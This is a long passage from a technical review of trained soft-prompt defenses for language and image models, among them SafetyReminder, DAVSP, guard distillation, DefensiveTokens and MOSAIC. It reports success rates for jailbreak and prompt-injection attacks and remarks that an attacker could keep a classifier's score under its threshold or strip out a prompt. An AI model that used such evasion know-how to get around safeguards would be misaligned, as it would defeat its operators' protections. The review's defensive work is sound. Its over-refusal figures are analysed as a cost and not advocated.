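After every 16 tokens the model generates, the software temporarily adds the soft prompt and runs the classifier. If the classifier's score exceeds 0.8, the prompt stays in the text and steers the model towards refusal. Otherwise the software removes it and the answer continues. The prompt's four vectors help to detect harm as well as to stop it. Unlike a prefix, they come after the request and the partial answer, so they can take in information from both. A user who watches the answer appear may still see the first harmful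 words before the model refuses.

Both main parts of the loss help lower the attack success rate. On LLaVA, the rate averaged over four tests was 78.4% with no defense, 74.7% after training without the two text losses, 19.7% after training without the classifier loss, and 6.2% with the full loss. Tang and colleagues suspect that a prompt trained only on hidden states learns to satisfy the classifier without making the model refuse.

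### Results on images, attacks and harmless questions

SafetyReminder's tests used three benchmarks and three types of attack. Two of the benchmarks, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, put the harmful content in the image and keep the text innocuous. The third, SPA-VL, also supplied the harmful training examples. Among the attacks, ImgJP alters the image, GCG adds text, and BAP changes both. The table gives attack success rates, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

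| Test | LLaVA, undefended | LLaVA, DRO | LLaVA, SafetyReminder | Qwen2-VL, undefended | Qwen2-VL, DRO | Qwen2-VL, SafetyReminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 74.9% | 69.7% | 2.6% | 26.6% | 23.4% | 0.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 58.2% | 47.0% | 12.7% | 13.2% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| SPA-VL | 45.6% | 18.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ImgJP | 86.6% | 83.2% | 4.4% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 8.0% |
| GCG | 94.0% | 64.0% | 5.0% | 79.0% | 64.0% | 9.0% |
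| BAP | 97.0% | 90.0% | 4.0% | 82.0% | 63.0% | 9.0% |

DRO did poorly here, but it was designed for text. The earlier version includes a fairer comparison, in which Tang and colleagues trained an ordinary eight-vector soft prompt on the same data and put it before the request. On LLaVA, this prompt nearly matched their reminder on three harmful benchmarks, with an average attack success rate of 3.9% compared with 3.2%. But when images were altered, attacks succeeded 61.8% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 3.6% with the reminder. The gap was also large on Qwen2-VL, where the rates were 53.0% and 7.9%.

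The classifier loss accounts for little of that gap. Without it, the strongest image attack on LLaVA succeeded 7.3% of the time, compared with 69.6% with the ordinary prompt. The larger benefit probably comes from training on half-written harmful answers and intervening at that stage, though the experiment didn't separate the two. Neither version describes an attack optimised against the reminder. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to keep the classifier's score below the threshold, so these results provide little evidence about adaptive attacks.

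The effect on harmless tasks was small. On MM-Vet, a set of 217 ordinary questions about images, LLaVA's score went from 27.9 to 28.0 and Qwen2-VL's from 52.3 to 52.6. Refusals rose from 2.3% to 3.7% for LLaVA and from 3.7% to 4.1% for Qwen2-VL. In the earlier version, Qwen2-VL's score fell from 59.0 to 55.8, but the ordinary soft prompt cut it to 31.3.

False alarms are more common than the refusal rates suggest. The earlier version tested its classifier on 400 harmless and 400 harmful prompts, and the published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 10% to 14% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. A false alarm doesn't always cause a refusal, because training also teaches the model to continue harmless answers after the prompt. The checks slowed generation by roughly 10%, far less than ACD's second input does.

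### A safety prompt around the image

A trained prompt can also consist of pixels. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the user's image slightly and surrounds it with a trained border 30 pixels wide. The border does not change the shrunken image's pixels, whereas earlier visual defences overlaid a pattern that made the picture harder for the model to read. The operator also adds a manually written safety prompt to the text.

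Training uses a harmfulness direction, which the researchers compute much as Arditi and colleagues do. If s is a request's position along this direction, the main loss is max(0, μ₊ − s) for a harmful request and max(0, s − μ₋) for a harmless one. The thresholds μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests. Once a request reaches its threshold, this loss is zero and pushes it no further. The researchers added the thresholds because unlimited separation badly damaged answers to harmless requests.

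LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 43.0% of FigStep requests without a defence, 44.2% with the handwritten prompt alone and 84.2% with both the prompt and the border. Qwen2-VL-7B resisted 96.8% with the handwritten prompt alone and 99.2% with both. General quality fell on some tests, but the border doesn't seem to be the cause. LLaVA's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of answers about everyday images, fell from 69.8 to 63.6 with the handwritten prompt, and adding the border didn't change it.

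A border trained on LLaVA-1.5-13B can be used with other models that accept images, but on the three tested, it improved FigStep resistance by only 0.6 to 3.0 points over the handwritten prompt. The researchers also tested 100 images optimised to cause harmful answers. LLaVA resisted 93% of them with the trained border and 81% with a border of random pixels. The researchers treat this only as a stress test because making such images requires access to the model's internals, which they assume real attackers lack.

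### Which results should carry over to text-only models

ACD has been tested on text-only models, while SafetyReminder still needs to be. Little in SafetyReminder's design requires an image, since it inserts its soft prompt into the written answer and the 2026 version trains its classifier on text prompts alone. Its results against GCG are the best reason to expect some benefit in a text-only model, because GCG changes only the text.

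The size of the benefit may differ. Tang and colleagues give two reasons for the delay. The first, that a model tends to continue in whatever direction its answer has started, applies equally to text-only models. The second is that information from the image reaches the text gradually, so the model may recognise the harm only after writing some of it. This second reason doesn't apply when the user's text states the harm openly.

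VLSafe, a benchmark in the earlier version, pairs openly harmful text with harmless images. The ordinary soft prompt did slightly better on it than the reminder, with attack success of 1.7% compared with 4.3% on LLaVA, and 0.3% compared with 2.0% on Qwen2-VL. A prompt before the text may therefore be enough for plainly worded harmful requests. Intervening later seems more useful when an attack has hidden the harm or already got the model to start complying.

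DAVSP's border can't be used with a text-only model, which has no image to surround. Its loss could still train an ordinary soft prompt, since it requires only hidden states and labels, and DRO already works in a similar way. A text-only model can also receive a trained vector at a deeper layer. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network to compute such a vector from each request, inserts it at a middle layer and reuses it for every token of the answer. This defence adapts to the request but, unlike SafetyReminder, not to the text the model has generated so far.

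## Comparisons with adapters, steering vectors and guard models

Most tests so far compare a trained prompt with another prompt or with no defence. An operator who controls the model's weights could also use a LoRA adapter, a steering vector (a fixed vector added to the hidden states at one layer), or a guard model that checks each answer. The most direct comparison comes from researchers at Qualcomm, a maker of phone chips, who wanted the protection of a guard model on devices with too little memory for two models. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) trained 100 vectors to make a model respond as if a guard were checking it, then tested adapters and steering vectors for the same purpose.

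### Distilling a guard model into a soft prompt

In a guarded system, the model writes an answer to a request, and the guard estimates the probability that the answer is safe. The user receives the answer if the guard labels it safe and a fixed refusal if not. Running the guard takes extra memory and computation, and the user sees nothing until the guard has checked the finished answer.

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the output of another system. Here, the frozen model with its soft prompt should keep its original answer where the guard would pass it and give the fixed refusal where the guard would not. For each training request, the software samples an answer from the model without the prompt, gets α from the guard and minimises

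Loss = − α · min(0, ln q(y) − ln α) − (1 − α) · min(0, ln q(refusal) − ln(1 − α)),

where q is the probability that the prompted model gives to a response. The first term preserves safe answers and the second teaches the refusal. Taking the minimum with zero acts as a cap. If the guard gives an answer only a 2% chance of being safe, the second term is about 2.24 while the refusal has a probability of 10%, and falls to zero once that probability reaches 98%. Training then stops pushing.

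The training data can be a plain list of requests, because the model writes the answers and the guard labels them. But the prompted model has a harder task than the guard, because it has to decide whether to refuse before it has written anything, while the guard reads a finished answer. The prompted model also learns the guard's mistakes.

### What the total-variation bound guarantees

The loss is an easier-to-train substitute for the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

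D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵣ |p(r) − q(r)|.

Here p(r) and q(r) are the probabilities that the guarded system and the prompted model give response r to the same request. The distance runs from 0 to 1. For any score φ that rates responses between −1 and 1, Alfarra and colleagues show that

|expected φ under p − expected φ under q| ≤ 2 · D_TV(p, q).

Suppose the guarded system refuses a request 90% of the time and gives a harmless answer 10% of the time. The prompted model refuses 85% of the time, gives the same harmless answer 10% of the time and gives a harmful answer 5% of the time. The distance is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. If harmless responses, including refusals, score 1 and harmful ones score −1, the guarded system averages 1.0 and the prompted model 0.9. This difference of 0.1 is the largest the bound allows, and it corresponds to a difference of five percentage points in safety rate.

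The bound holds for each request separately, but training reduces the average distance over many requests. An average of 0.05 over 10,000 requests could mean a distance of 0.05 on every request, or a perfect match on 9,500 and complete failure on 500, and an attacker would look for those 500. The bound therefore gives no protection in the worst case, and the average may be higher on requests unlike those in training.

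The bound may also be loose on long answers, because the distance counts any change of wording as a difference and can be large even when the meaning has hardly changed. Alfarra and colleagues publish training loss curves but no measured distances, so the theorem motivates their choice of objective but does not quantify how safe their models are.

### Safety gains and running costs

Alfarra and colleagues tested four small chat models with one to three billion parameters, storing each weight in 4 bits to save memory, as is done on phones. They trained the prompts in a single pass over 10,000 requests from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels, and tested them on 400 HarmBench requests. They used Llama Guard 3 1B as the guard during training and Llama Guard 3 8B to evaluate the results.

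Adding the guard model raised Llama3-1B's safety rate from 71% to 99%. The soft prompt achieved part of that gain, improving safety by 20% on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-3B, and needed far less computation to run. The table lists the computation in billions of arithmetic operations per token, with 512 tokens of context.

| Model | Model alone | Added by guard model | Added by soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
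| Llama3-1B | 2.15 | 2.45 (+114%) | 0.20 (+9%) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.84 | 2.44 (+86%) | 0.26 (+9%) |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.55 | 2.45 (+54%) | 0.45 (+10%) |
| Llama3-3B | 6.24 | 2.44 (+39%) | 0.56 (+9%) |

The prompt adds 9% to 10% to the computation in every row and takes less than 1% more memory. The guard adds the same amount of computation to each model, which more than doubles the total for the smallest model but increases it by only 39% for Llama3-3B. A one-billion-parameter guard would add relatively little to a much larger model, so the case for distillation is strongest on small devices.

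The size of the safety gain depends on the judge. The original judge belongs to the same family as the training guard, so both may miss the same unsafe answers, and the prompt may have learned what this family labels as unsafe. With Granite Guardian, an IBM guard model, as the judge, the prompt raised the share of safe answers from 92.25% to 98.25% for Llama3-1B and from 95.75% to 98.50% for Llama3-3B. These gains are much smaller in percentage points, but the prompt still removed 77% of the unsafe answers on the first model and 65% on the second, which is good evidence that it learned more than one guard family's labels.

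The safety gain also depended on the training requests, and was smaller for prompts trained on 5,000 requests from ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about social groups. More vectors gave more protection but required more computation, so Alfarra and colleagues settled on 100 as a compromise.

Results on jailbreaks were mixed. On 500 published jailbreak prompts, the safety rate rose by just over 5% on the two Llama models. In a separate test of one well-known jailbreak, Llama3-3B's safety rate rose from 37% to 77%. Neither test used attacks designed to defeat the trained prompt, and Alfarra and colleagues expect that a strong attacker with full access to the model could defeat it.

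### LoRA and steering vectors at equal size

The same loss can train an adapter or a steering vector. Alfarra and colleagues compared a soft prompt with a LoRA adapter that had the same number of trained parameters, using seven learning rates. The soft prompt was safer at every rate on both Llama3-1B and Llama3-3B, in some cases by more than 20%.

This shows that a soft prompt makes better use of a very small number of trainable parameters, but few operators are limited to so few. Matching the parameter count of 100 prompt vectors restricted LoRA to a rank of 2 or 3, where rank is the width of its two thin matrices. Ranks of 16 to 64 are common in safety work. The learning rates, which ran from 0.0006 to 0.003, may also have favoured the prompt. Another comparison described below trained LoRA at 0.00016. Larger models and adapters can need lower rates, so the difference doesn't prove that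 LoRA was at a disadvantage, but its best learning rate may have been outside the range tested.

The steering vector helped slightly on Llama3-1B and made Llama3-3B less safe. Alfarra and colleagues blame its limited capacity, since it is a single vector at layer 13 with far fewer parameters than the prompt. It is also poorly suited to the task because adding a constant vector shifts the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests alike, whereas distillation requires the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones as before.

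Alfarra and colleagues also trained the soft prompt with other objectives. Training it to predict the text of the training set gave small gains at low learning rates and reduced safety at higher ones. Rewarding the model directly for answers that the guard labelled safe had little effect on HarmBench results.

Replacing total variation with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, gave similar safety but far more over-refusal. On 2,000 harmless BeaverTails requests, Llama3-3B refused 27.25% without a prompt, 35.9% with the guard, 36.1% with the total-variation prompt and 84.6% with the KL prompt. In theory, the KL loss pushes the prompt in the same directions but without the cap, which may explain the difference. The total-variation prompt still increased refusals by about a third, almost exactly as the guard did, so it seems to have inherited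 the guard's errors along with its protection.

### Comparison with larger adapters

Tests with larger adapters produce a different ranking. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposed 50-vector soft prompts as safety updates that vendors could ship between model releases. Training first makes the model imitate a safer reference model's answers, then applies DPO with those answers as the preferred ones in each pair.

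The comparison used LoRA adapters trained on Llama-2-7B with the same data and the same two steps. The test scored toxicity from 0 to 1, using prompts that tend to draw out offensive text.

| Method | Trained parameters | Final toxicity | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 0.21 | 24% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 0.24 | 22.5% |
| Soft prompt | 0.2 million | 0.24 | 2.5% |

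The LoRA adapter did slightly better than the soft prompt, which has 200 times fewer parameters. LoRA also did better when both methods had less training data. The soft prompt's speed advantage matters less than it appears to in the table, because merging the adapter into the weights removes the extra running time. Once the adapter is merged, though, the operator can't switch the defence off for some requests.

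Other papers also test LoRA with fewer constraints than Alfarra and colleagues did. *MOSAIC* compares its prompt-module method with larger LoRA adapters. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning and presents LoRA as a way to add refusals without the usual loss of reasoning ability.

Arif and colleagues report stronger results on harmful requests. They first fine-tuned three models to be more compliant, so that 68% to 70% of 320 HarmBench requests succeeded. A handwritten safety prompt lowered the success rate to between 28.1% and 57.4%, and the soft prompt lowered it to zero on all three models. The success rate of each of three jailbreak methods fell from 100% to 0%.

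There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The soft prompt was trained for this task only on harmful requests, and the tests included no harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would have achieved the same perfect score. The published perplexities, which measure how predictable the answers are, are also identical to four decimal places for the prompted model and the reference model on all three pairs. Two different models would hardly ever match so closely, and the sample answers in the paper differ in wording, so this looks like a reporting error. The toxicity comparison is more credible because its results vary as real measurements do.

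### Trained tokens against prompt injection

A more thorough comparison with fine-tuning comes from research on a different threat, prompt injection, in which the user is honest but an attacker has planted instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained five vectors that go before the whole input and make the model follow only the user's instructions.

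They trained the five vectors on 51,000 instructions and added an injection to half of them. The desired answer was always the undefended model's answer to the clean version, which helps preserve the model's usual style. They then trained LoRA adapters and whole models with the same loss and data. The five vectors contain about 20,000 numbers, while the rank-64 adapters changed 0.34% of the weights, or tens of millions of numbers. The table gives averages over four models with seven or eight billion parameters. All rows except the last are attack success rates.

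| Test | No defence | Five trained tokens | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | 27.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SEP | 79.6% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, fixed injections | 74.6% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| AlpacaFarm, optimised injections | 95.2% | 48.8% | 38.4% | 28.8% |
| InjecAgent (models that use tools) | 26.6% | 5.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Answer quality (AlpacaEval2 win rate) | 29.8% | 29.7% | 29.6% | 28.1% |

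Five tuned tokens defended against fixed injections about as well as a LoRA adapter more than a thousand times larger. They did worse than the adapter when the attacker optimised against the defence and when the model was using tools. There were also large differences between models that the average doesn't show. Optimised injections succeeded against Llama3-8B 37.5% of the time with the tokens and 4.8% with LoRA, but the tokens did better on Falcon3-7B, where the injections succeeded 59.4% of the time, compared with 73.1% with LoRA.

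Chen, Wang and colleagues state that the method does not apply to jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. Prompt injection may also be easier for a short prompt to defend against than harmful requests are. The software marks the user's instruction and the outside data separately, so the same rule applies to every topic, whereas a defence against harmful requests has to judge what the user is asking for.

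Some of their design findings are still relevant to safety prompts. When the five vectors were placed at the end of the input instead of the start, fixed injections never succeeded on Llama3.1-8B, but the model's win rate fell from 28.5% to 5.1%. Placing a prompt after the request is therefore not necessarily better, even though the prompt can in theory take in information from the request there.

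The best starting values also seem to depend on the task. Chen, Wang and colleagues got better answers by starting from random numbers than from the embeddings of a written instruction, and their trained vectors ended up more than 100 times as large as those of real tokens. For Arif and colleagues, by contrast, starting from a written instruction raised the share of prompts without a toxic answer from 34% to 82%. Zheng and colleagues' DRO prompts, which also started from text, stayed close to their starting values.

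### When ordinary prompt tuning weakens safety

Soft prompts trained for purposes unrelated to safety can also make a model less safe. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, fine-tuned four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters on ordinary conversations to compare LoRA, prompt tuning and two other methods. They then tested the tuned models on 330 harmful requests, with Llama Guard 2 as the main judge.

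On one of the two conversation datasets, prompt tuning lowered the average safety rate by 6.3 percentage points with 20 vectors, 8.2 with 50 and 13.2 with 100. LoRA raised it by 4.9 points at rank 4, 6.1 at rank 8 and 7.1 at rank 16. The difference between the two methods also appeared with a second judge. GPT-4.1 rated 28.5% of answers unsafe after prompt tuning and 15.8% after LoRA, close to Llama Guard's 28.8% and 13.8%.

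Across all the settings, safety fell by a statistically significant amount after prompt tuning, but the direct difference between prompt tuning and LoRA was not significant. The effect also varied by model. Llama 3's safety stayed fairly stable with every method, while Mistral's often rose with LoRA and fell sharply with the prompt-based methods. The ranking of the methods was similar when Taraghi and colleagues trained on programming tasks instead of conversations.

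They suggest that adapters leave a model's safeguards more intact, whereas prompts alter the representation of the input and may bypass those safeguards. Another possible explanation is that some of the prompts had barely trained. Taraghi and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.001, while Chen, Wang and colleagues found that even 0.01 was too low for their tokens. The two studies may have used different optimisers, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But the software that Taraghi and colleagues used normally starts a soft prompt from random values, and at such low rates the prompt's vectors may have stayed close to those values.

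Even random vectors can make a model considerably less safe. In a side experiment by Alfarra and colleagues, adding an untrained soft prompt to Llama3-1B lowered its safety rate on HarmBench from 71% to 49.75%. Such an effect would also explain why longer prompts did more harm in Taraghi and colleagues' tests, whereas longer prompts trained for safety gave more protection. Whatever the cause, an operator who adds a soft prompt for any purpose should retest the model's refusals.

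### Evidence from phones and deployment

Alfarra and colleagues ran their prompts on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 chip, but the benchmarks they published from the phone measure usefulness, not safety. With the total-variation prompt, accuracy on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics, fell from 52.5% to 48.5%, and the share of instructions followed on IFEval fell from 68.9% to 65.4%. The KL prompt did slightly better on IFEval, at 67.7%, but worse on GSM8K, at 45.1%. The total-variation prompt's loss of about four points is noticeable in a model that already fails nearly half of the mathematics problems, though it may be acceptable on a device that can't hold a guard model.

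A soft prompt on a phone mainly protects people who use the software as supplied, since an owner with access to the model's files could remove the prompt. The owner could also remove a guard model, whereas a fine-tuned model has no separate part to remove.

Prompt tuning has practical advantages for a vendor. Arif and colleagues report that their safety update is a 4.71-megabyte file, compared with about 13 gigabytes for a full model, and took about 1.7 GPU-hours to train. Chen, Wang and colleagues note that a provider can process requests with and without their DefensiveTokens in the same batch, so each developer can choose whether to use them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained its own set for Llama 3.1-8B, so at least one group other than the inventors has used the method.

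These are still laboratory tests and proposals, not reports from a live service with real users and attackers. Soft prompts still appear to be uncommon for any purpose. Among 49,982 parameter-efficient models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, Taraghi and colleagues counted 48,007 that used LoRA and 640 that used prompt tuning. Those counts don't cover commercial services, whose operators could add a soft prompt without publishing it.

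## Experiments on prompt modules that the operator switches on

An operator can't install only part of a global prompt. *Soft Begging* (Ostermann, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposed dividing the defence into modules, each a soft prompt trained against one type of attack. An operator could then use only the modules that an application needs and train a new one when a new threat appears. In later experiments, separately trained modules often disrupted one another. MOSAIC, a method published in March 2026, largely solved this problem by training modules in combination, though only for five fairly simple content rules.

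### The Soft Begging proposal

The name refers to handwritten safety prompts, which Ostermann and colleagues regard as "begging" the model to ignore harmful instructions. To train a module, an operator collects clean requests, corrupted versions of them, and the model's answers to both. Training then adjusts the soft prompt until the model answers the corrupted request as it answered the clean one. The operator could merge several modules or use a filter that identifies the type of threat and picks the matching module.

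The proposal is an extended abstract with no experiments, and it presents the method's advantages as conjectures. One conjecture is that trained vectors always control a model more effectively than text does, which would give a soft prompt an advantage over any text attack. Later evidence goes against this, because attackers who optimised their text against DefensiveTokens, the trained vectors that protect against prompt injection, still succeeded about half the time.

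Ostermann and colleagues also expect a soft prompt to train far faster than a whole model. But Chen and colleagues, who developed DefensiveTokens, report that training either one takes a similar amount of computation, because the gradients have to pass through the whole model both times. Training DefensiveTokens took an hour on four data-centre GPUs, so an operator could still repeat it for each new threat.

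Developers can use or omit DefensiveTokens, which therefore work as a single module of the kind that *Soft Begging* describes. Chen and colleagues note that a provider could also switch a LoRA adapter on and off, but would have to change its infrastructure. However, they tested only one module, and getting several to work at once is harder.

### Why separately trained modules interfere

The attention formula suggests one cause of interference. A module with a total exponentiated score of 2.5 gets 20% of the attention when the rest of the text has a total of 10. If the operator adds a second module with a score of 10, the first module's share falls to 2.5/22.5, or 11%, which nearly halves its effect on the output. Separate training doesn't prevent this, because the modules are not combined until the operator uses them together. Their order can matter too, since a later module takes in information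 from an earlier one.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, measured interference by comparing modules trained separately with modules trained together. For two modules, they define it as approximately

‖H(x, s₁, s₂) − H(x, j₁, j₂)‖,

where H is a layer's output for input x, s₁ and s₂ are the separately trained modules, and j₁ and j₂ are the jointly trained ones. They also derive a lower bound on this quantity, which rises with the size of the numbers in each module. Modules that push harder therefore tend to interfere more.

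Interference also grew with each layer that received trained vectors, which favours soft prompts over prefixes. Huang and colleagues tested this by having a model write restaurant reviews with a specified sentiment and type of cuisine. Combining two modules lowered average accuracy by 23.3 percentage points for prefix-tuning, to 58.3%, and by 7.3 points for prompt tuning, to 48.2%. But the prompt-tuning modules averaged only about 55% when used alone, so they had less accuracy to lose. Their own method adds trained gates that limit each module's influence, and it reached 79.9% with two modules. The gates sit inside the model's layers, so an operator can't install them just by adding vectors to the input.

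Refusal modules may also conflict because each is trained to leave answers outside its own topic unchanged. If the operator turns on one module that blocks requests about alcohol and another that blocks requests about betting, the betting module pushes the model towards refusing a request about betting, while the alcohol module pushes it towards answering normally.

### Merging, stacking and joining modules

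Soft prompts can be combined by adding their values. Belanec, Ostermann and colleagues (2024), in *Task Prompt Vectors*, subtracted each prompt's starting values from its trained values, then added the differences for two tasks. They tested 55 pairs of ordinary language tasks on the small T5-base model. The combined prompts maintained performance on most tasks with two possible answers, but for some pairs of dissimilar tasks they worked on only one. They highlighted pairs that retained more than half of the original performance on both tasks, a standard that would be far too low for safety rules.

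Arif and colleagues tested combinations of safety modules on Llama-2-7B, using one 50-vector module against toxic language and another against gender bias. They generated 25 answers to each prompt. The toxic rate below is the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer, and the gendered-language score is the share of generated sentences containing words such as "he" or "her".

| Configuration | Toxic rate | Gendered-language score |
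|---|---|---|
| No module | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity module alone | 43% | 0.70 |
| Bias module alone | 0% | 0.01 |
| Average of the two modules | 100% | 0.60 |
| Bias module trained with the toxicity module in place | 83% | 0.15 |
| One module trained on toxicity, then on bias | 58% | 0.09 |
| The same, with toxicity examples mixed into the second stage | 58% | 0.03 |

Averaging the modules removed all protection against toxicity. The bias module's 0% toxic rate is misleading because text quality fell sharply. Training one module on both risks in turn gave the best compromise, but the operator could no longer switch the two rules on and off separately. Mixing in earlier examples didn't lower the toxic rate, though it made the answers to the toxicity prompts more fluent.

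Arif and colleagues conclude that simple concatenation can combine modules for several risks. Their results don't support this, since they never tested two separately trained modules together. In the closest test, they trained the second module with the first already in place, and the model still lost most of its protection against toxicity. The bias results may also contain a reporting error. The paper's other bias measure, which uses the model's internal scores for male and female pronouns, equals the gendered-language score to three decimal places in each of the last three rows, even though the two measures capture different things.

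Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, tested modules together, but for style and format. Each module was a single trained vector for a rule such as "answer in Spanish" or "use 10 to 50 words". The researchers then froze these vectors and used pairs of rules to train a joining token, another vector placed between modules. The table shows how often the open model Qwen3-8B followed all the active rules. "Familiar" means that every rule had appeared in the joining token's training, and "new" means that at least one had not.

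| Method | Two rules, familiar | Two rules, new | Three rules, familiar | Three rules, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Modules with joining token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |

If the model followed each rule independently 90% of the time, it would follow two rules together 81% of the time and three rules 73% of the time. With three familiar modules side by side, it followed all three rules only 59.6% of the time, so interference seems to grow as the operator adds modules. Accuracy also depended on the order of the modules. With three side by side, the best and worst orders differed by an average of 55.8 percentage points. The joining token reduced the gap to 25.5 points, which is still more than the 18.1 points for written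 instructions.

The joining token was trained only on pairs but also helped with triples, which suggests that modules don't need training on every combination. Nobody has shown that this carries over to refusals. Software can check Radevski and colleagues' rules exactly, and each rule applies to every answer, whereas a safety module has to act on only some requests.

### How MOSAIC trains modules together

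MOSAIC trains a few vectors, called control tokens, for each category of restricted content and keeps the model frozen. An operator puts the tokens for the relevant categories in front of the request. For example, a service for children could block alcohol and betting, while a service for adults blocks neither.

The active categories vary between training examples. The model should refuse a request that falls into an active category and answer other requests as usual. Training the tokens together lets them adjust to one another, which separately trained modules cannot do.

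The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of categories. Five categories have 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible combinations: 5 single categories, 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 sets of four and 1 set of five. MOSAIC therefore fixes the number of examples for each combination size instead of for each combination. With 500 examples per size, each single category gets 100 and each pair gets 50. Covering all five sizes takes 2,500 examples, compared with 15,500 if every combination had 500.

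This saving leaves fewer examples for each combination as the list of categories grows. Twenty categories form 190 pairs, so 500 examples would provide fewer than three per pair. The tokens would then have to generalise to many combinations that were absent from the training data. The joining-token results make this plausible, although accuracy fell on new combinations.

A second part of the training limits over-refusal. For a harmless request, the software runs the frozen model with and without the control tokens and compares its predictions at each token of the answer. The loss penalises differences, which keeps the answer close to the original model's. This is a form of distillation, as in Alfarra and colleagues' method, but the teacher is the original model instead of a guard.

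An ordinary training example only identifies the correct next token, while the distillation term also gives the probability the original model assigned to every alternative. In the MOSAIC experiments, adding more harmless examples helped little once they equalled the harmful ones in number. The setting that balances the parts of the loss affected over-refusal more than safety. The model refused nearly all restricted requests at settings from 0.4 to 1.6, but over-refusal was lowest between 0.8 and 1.2.

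### MOSAIC's results

On Llama-3.1-8B, five tokens per category made the model refuse between 99.8% and 100% of the requests it was meant to refuse. Over-refusal fell from 4.3% to 1.8% as more categories became active, and from 8.4% to 2.9% on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The tokens had almost no effect on general language ability.

Over-refusal falls even though the model has more rules to enforce. The developers suggest that training on richer combinations teaches the model a more precise boundary. The test may also become easier. With only the alcohol module on, the model should still answer requests about betting or addiction, which are similar to those it has learned to refuse. When the betting and addiction modules are on too, fewer borderline requests remain for it to answer.

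Written instructions did much worse. At best, they made the model refuse 76.7% of restricted requests, and this fell to 44.5% as more categories were active. This fits the earlier finding that models struggle to enforce many written rules at once. However, written instructions nearly matched the joining token in Radevski and colleagues' tests, so how poorly such instructions perform may depend on the rules, the wording and the model.

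A LoRA adapter with 33.6 million trained parameters was a stronger competing method, refusing 98% to 99.5% of restricted requests with over-refusal of 6% to 7%. Five control tokens for each of five categories have 102,400 parameters (5 × 5 × 4,096), about 330 times fewer. Even one token per category gave a refusal rate above 98% and over-refusal below 10%. Adding tokens mainly reduced over-refusal.

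MOSAIC's lower over-refusal may come from its training rather than from tokens being inherently more precise than adapters. The adapter's training labelled examples only as ones to refuse or to answer. MOSAIC's training also specified which categories were active, and its developers credit this extra information for the difference. An adapter trained on the same combinations of categories, with the same distillation term, might over-refuse as rarely. The comparison does show that a small set of tokens can match a much larger adapter on these rules, whereas in Arif and colleagues' toxicity test the larger adapter did slightly better.

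### What happens without combined training

MOSAIC's developers also trained the tokens for each category separately and then activated them together. The refusal rate dropped to about 50% with two active categories and 33% with three. The paper's wording could also mean that the rate fell short of full MOSAIC's by these amounts, but then the gap would shrink as categories are added, and the paper says it widens.

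These rates are close to one in two and one in three, as would be expected if only one module worked. The developers similarly suggest that one token may dominate and suppress the rest. This is the most direct evidence that refusal modules need to be trained together, although it comes from one model and one set of categories.

The distillation term reduced over-refusal even when the tokens were trained separately, especially when only one category was active. Combining it with joint training reduced over-refusal further.

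### Adding categories later

MOSAIC's developers tested whether they could add new categories without retraining the whole set, because a modular defence is much less useful if every new rule requires retraining all the old ones. They started with two categories, then added one more, two at once, or two in succession.

| Categories | Llama-3.1-8B, refused | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Llama-3.2-3B, refused | Llama-3.2-3B, over-refusal |
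|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial two | 99.8% | 4.3% | 99.3% | 3.3% |
| One added | 99.4% | 2.1% | 99.5% | 3.4% |
| Two added at once | 99.6% | 2.3% | 99.4% | 3.6% |
| Two added in succession | 99.8% | 2.8% | 99.3% | 4.2% |

Refusal rates barely changed. Over-refusal stayed below its starting level on the larger model but rose slightly on the smaller one, with the largest rise after two successive additions. If each addition raised over-refusal by a similar amount, the increase could become noticeable after ten or twenty additions, but the experiment stopped at four categories.

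### Limits of the MOSAIC tests

The five categories are alcohol, betting, horror, sex and addiction. They suit a service that has to follow local law or protect younger users. Because they are mostly topics, a model can enforce rules on them largely by recognising what a request is about. Rules on weapons or fraud are harder to enforce because the model has to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same subject.

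The training and test requests also came from the same source, so high test scores are weak evidence that the modules would recognise requests written in another style. Intensive manual filtering kept the dataset small, and the developers acknowledge that it may miss many edge cases that arise in open use. They tested no model larger than eight billion parameters.

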